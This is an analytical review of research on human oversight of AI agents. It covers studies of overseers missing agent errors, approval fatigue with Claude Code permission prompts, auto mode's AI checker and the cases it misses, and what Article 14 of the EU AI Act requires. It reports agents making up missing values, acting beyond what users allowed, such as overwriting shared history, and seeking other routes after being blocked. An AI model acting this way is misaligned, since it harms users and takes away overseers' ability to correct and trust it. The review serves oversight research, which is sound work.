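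| Type of manipulation | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The paper says that oversight reduced people's susceptibility in 14 of 16 tasks, but its figures show an improvement in ten, no change in four and worse results in two. The percentages also suggest that each is based on about a dozen people at most.

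People often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This caution is useful, but someone who stopped every agent would avoid every manipulation and complete no tasks. A fuller test would also count how many runs people stopped when nothing was wrong.

Participants reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns when they watched the agent than when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its browser and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

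### The three Magentic-UI studies

In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three studies, participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later rather than watch it, which makes the trace and the final check more important. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

In the first study, people used Magentic-UI's standard trace, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once, to encourage multitasking. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine attempts, while working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium went wrong in ten of 12.

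The agent's most common mistake in the aquarium task was to estimate the youth ticket price when it couldn't find it. This happened to six participants, and three noticed, but none of those three found the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

These results show that people can miss important errors with a standard trace, but they don't show that the trace caused the misses. There was no other interface for comparison, and the agent's failure to find the price would have been a problem with any display. Some participants also chose not to check. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

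The second study compared three types of summary of finished runs. A flowchart showed the steps, a cited text explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the cited text and 15 of 23 with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for each of the others.

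Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. People's written explanations of their decisions are more informative. Those who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because a step like "search for ticket prices" looks equally sensible whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

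For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took people to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this redesign and four with the standard trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

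The table gives the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*):

| Measure | Standard trace | Redesign | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

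With the redesigned interface, people made 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

A sample of twelve people is too small to establish much about these differences. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, and the interval for speed is consistent with no effect. To reliably detect a rise from 73% to 77%, researchers would need roughly 1,700 independent judgements per interface. They would need nearly 180 even to detect a rise to 85%.

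The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. It is based on 11 missed errors per interface and treats them as independent, although the same person may have missed more than one. The increase is a reason to test the design further, but it doesn't establish that the redesign causes false confidence.

The ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Someone who relied on the tick was checking the agent's answer against the agent's own claim. To remedy this, overseers could mark the requirements themselves before seeing the ticks, a form of cognitive forcing. The interface could also replace each tick with the evidence for it, such as the page that lists the ticket price.

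A working version of the redesign would also need software to write the requirements and assumptions. That software could leave out the one assumption that mattered, so the hand-made version may be more helpful than a working one.

### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how 36 people who knew at least basic Python oversaw a coding agent. Each person used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that a set of basic tests detected, and in the other two it had a silent defect that those tests didn't detect. People could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

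People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so it was a poor guide to which code needed further review.

Most people did check the code. The researchers traced how far each check got:

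| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between cases where people checked something and cases where they checked the right thing. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

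An interface that only counts checks would therefore not reveal the main problem. It could instead list the requirements the tests covered, so that someone would see that no test included a refund. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this kind of support but didn't test it.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent repairing the code after they found the defect, so a long session doesn't necessarily mean a thorough search. Still, time distinguished fixed defects from missed ones better than the physiological measures did. Heart rate did not differ reliably. Some gaze measures differed across the whole group, but those differences disappeared or reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other.

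Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were. On a five-point scale, those 16 people rated their thoroughness almost a point higher on the task where they had fixed the defect. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether people checked an agent's next piece of work more carefully after seeing it fail. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers suggest that a failure makes people more alert, but only briefly.

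Fading alone can't explain these figures. If people had returned to their usual level of care, they should have fixed about 39% of silent defects, the rate among those who hadn't yet seen a failure in that round. They fixed one in 11, or 9%. All 11 results came from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing the silent defect 75% of the time in the easiest and 8% in the hardest. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for the task, but six people are too few to rule out that they were less careful or less skilled than the others.

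Feedback on people's own misses may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants found out which of their solutions were correct. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose them better and interpreted the results better. Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone received the feedback.

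The share of silent defects that programmers fixed also rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company that gives coding agents to beginners may therefore get programs that those beginners can't check.

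### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running most commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

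A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because most commands may be safe. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 30 of the commands are dangerous. Two reviewers could have the same approval rate:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and makes no mistakes | 97% | 30 | 0 |
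| Blocks 3% of commands at random | 97% | About 1 | About 29 |

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands.

Planting known errors, or seeding, can distinguish these reviewers, provided that the test also counts the safe commands they block.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

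This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have approved prompts quickly from the start. But about 83% approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Some may have arrived with the habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood the command. Reducing the number of prompts would do little to help people who can't tell what a command does.

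The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. And Anthropic was testing its own product, an automatic checker that it wanted to make the default. An independent test with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing.

There is some evidence of a similar trend in code review. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as people used the agents for longer, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Fatigue could explain this, but people may also have learned to give better instructions and so received better code.

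### Choosing what to ask people

Per-action approval assumes that the reviewer can judge each step in isolation. A command to delete a folder may be safe or disastrous depending on what the agent put there earlier, and a short prompt may omit that history. In the Magentic-UI studies, people who returned to a prompt also wanted to suggest an alternative, not just accept or refuse.

When people review a plan instead of individual permission requests, they have fewer decisions to make and more context for each one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they are better at catching dangerous ones, since they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or have changed their mind. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in plans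 and measuring how many people catch.

Reviewing a plan also can't catch problems that arise later. The aquarium agent made up the youth price only after failing to find the real one, so its plan could have been sound. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that 37 of the original errors arose while the agents were setting up the task or making planning decisions. Some of those decisions came after work had begun, so reviewing the initial plan could have caught at most about four in ten of the original errors.

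Waiting until the end of a run to review it can leave an early error unnoticed for most of the run. The typical error entered 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of 50. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became apparent, and in most of those runs none of the agents acted on it. An alert could direct the overseer to that evidence while there was still time to stop the run.

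The AI model that labelled these runs could use the fact that each one had failed. The evidence would probably have been harder to spot while the run was in progress. The sample also left out successful runs, where apparent contradictions could lead to false alarms.

Risk-based prompts are a compromise in which the software lets routine actions through and asks a person only about those that could do serious harm. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, and five of them, spread throughout, are dangerous. If the software asks about all 200, most of the dangerous ones will probably come after the fiftieth prompt, when Anthropic's testers blocked about 5% of dangerous actions. If it asks only about the five, they would all come up in the early prompts, when testers blocked about 17%. At those rates, risk-based prompts would more than triple the share of dangerous actions that people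 blocked, but five in six would still get through.

People might do better than this with fewer prompts, because a larger share of the prompts would involve real danger and each would deserve more attention. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for instance before placing an order. Dangerous actions that the software failed to flag would still get through.

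### Letting software approve routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode goes further and lets software make most of the decisions. It allows file reading and edits within the project without checks. For most other actions, an AI model compares the agent's proposed action with what the user asked for. If the model blocks the action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to the user.

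The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a bad command approved. This also hides useful information. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, for example, the model can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and missed 116. People blocked only six of those 116. Adding a human reviewer who behaved like these testers would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

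Auto mode did less well in Anthropic's earlier tests. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing changes to important systems themselves.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't necessarily authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The user is the best person to settle whether they gave permission, even if software is better at recognising a dangerous command. A prompt could therefore read "Did you also want to delete the shared copies?" instead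 of showing a line of code and a request for approval. None of these studies tested such prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the seeded test because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

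### When people interrupt instead of approving

Experienced users seem to rely less on individual approvals. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises Anthropic data in which new users auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

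These users may be moving from checking every step to watching for problems. They may also interrupt more because they approve less in advance, so more unwanted actions get started. The figures don't show whether they step in early enough. People who stay for 750 sessions also probably differ from those who give up after ten.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In the Alex Turner case, resetting the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name. An overseer would need a list of the changes the agent made outside itself and a way to reverse each one. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also wanted to go back to a faulty step, correct it and continue from there instead of starting over.

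### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

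- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it safely to a halt.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. But when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

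Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed its application to these dates. An ordinary coding or shopping agent isn't high-risk just because it acts on its own, but an agent that ranks job applicants generally would be.

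It is easier to check that an AI agent has a stop button than to show that people oversee it effectively. Warnings about relying too much on the AI didn't prevent over-reliance in the DeepMind fact-checking experiments. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even though the approval prompt let them refuse it. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. A developer could measure the share they do catch by deliberately inserting errors, and could also report whether people acted before the harm was done.
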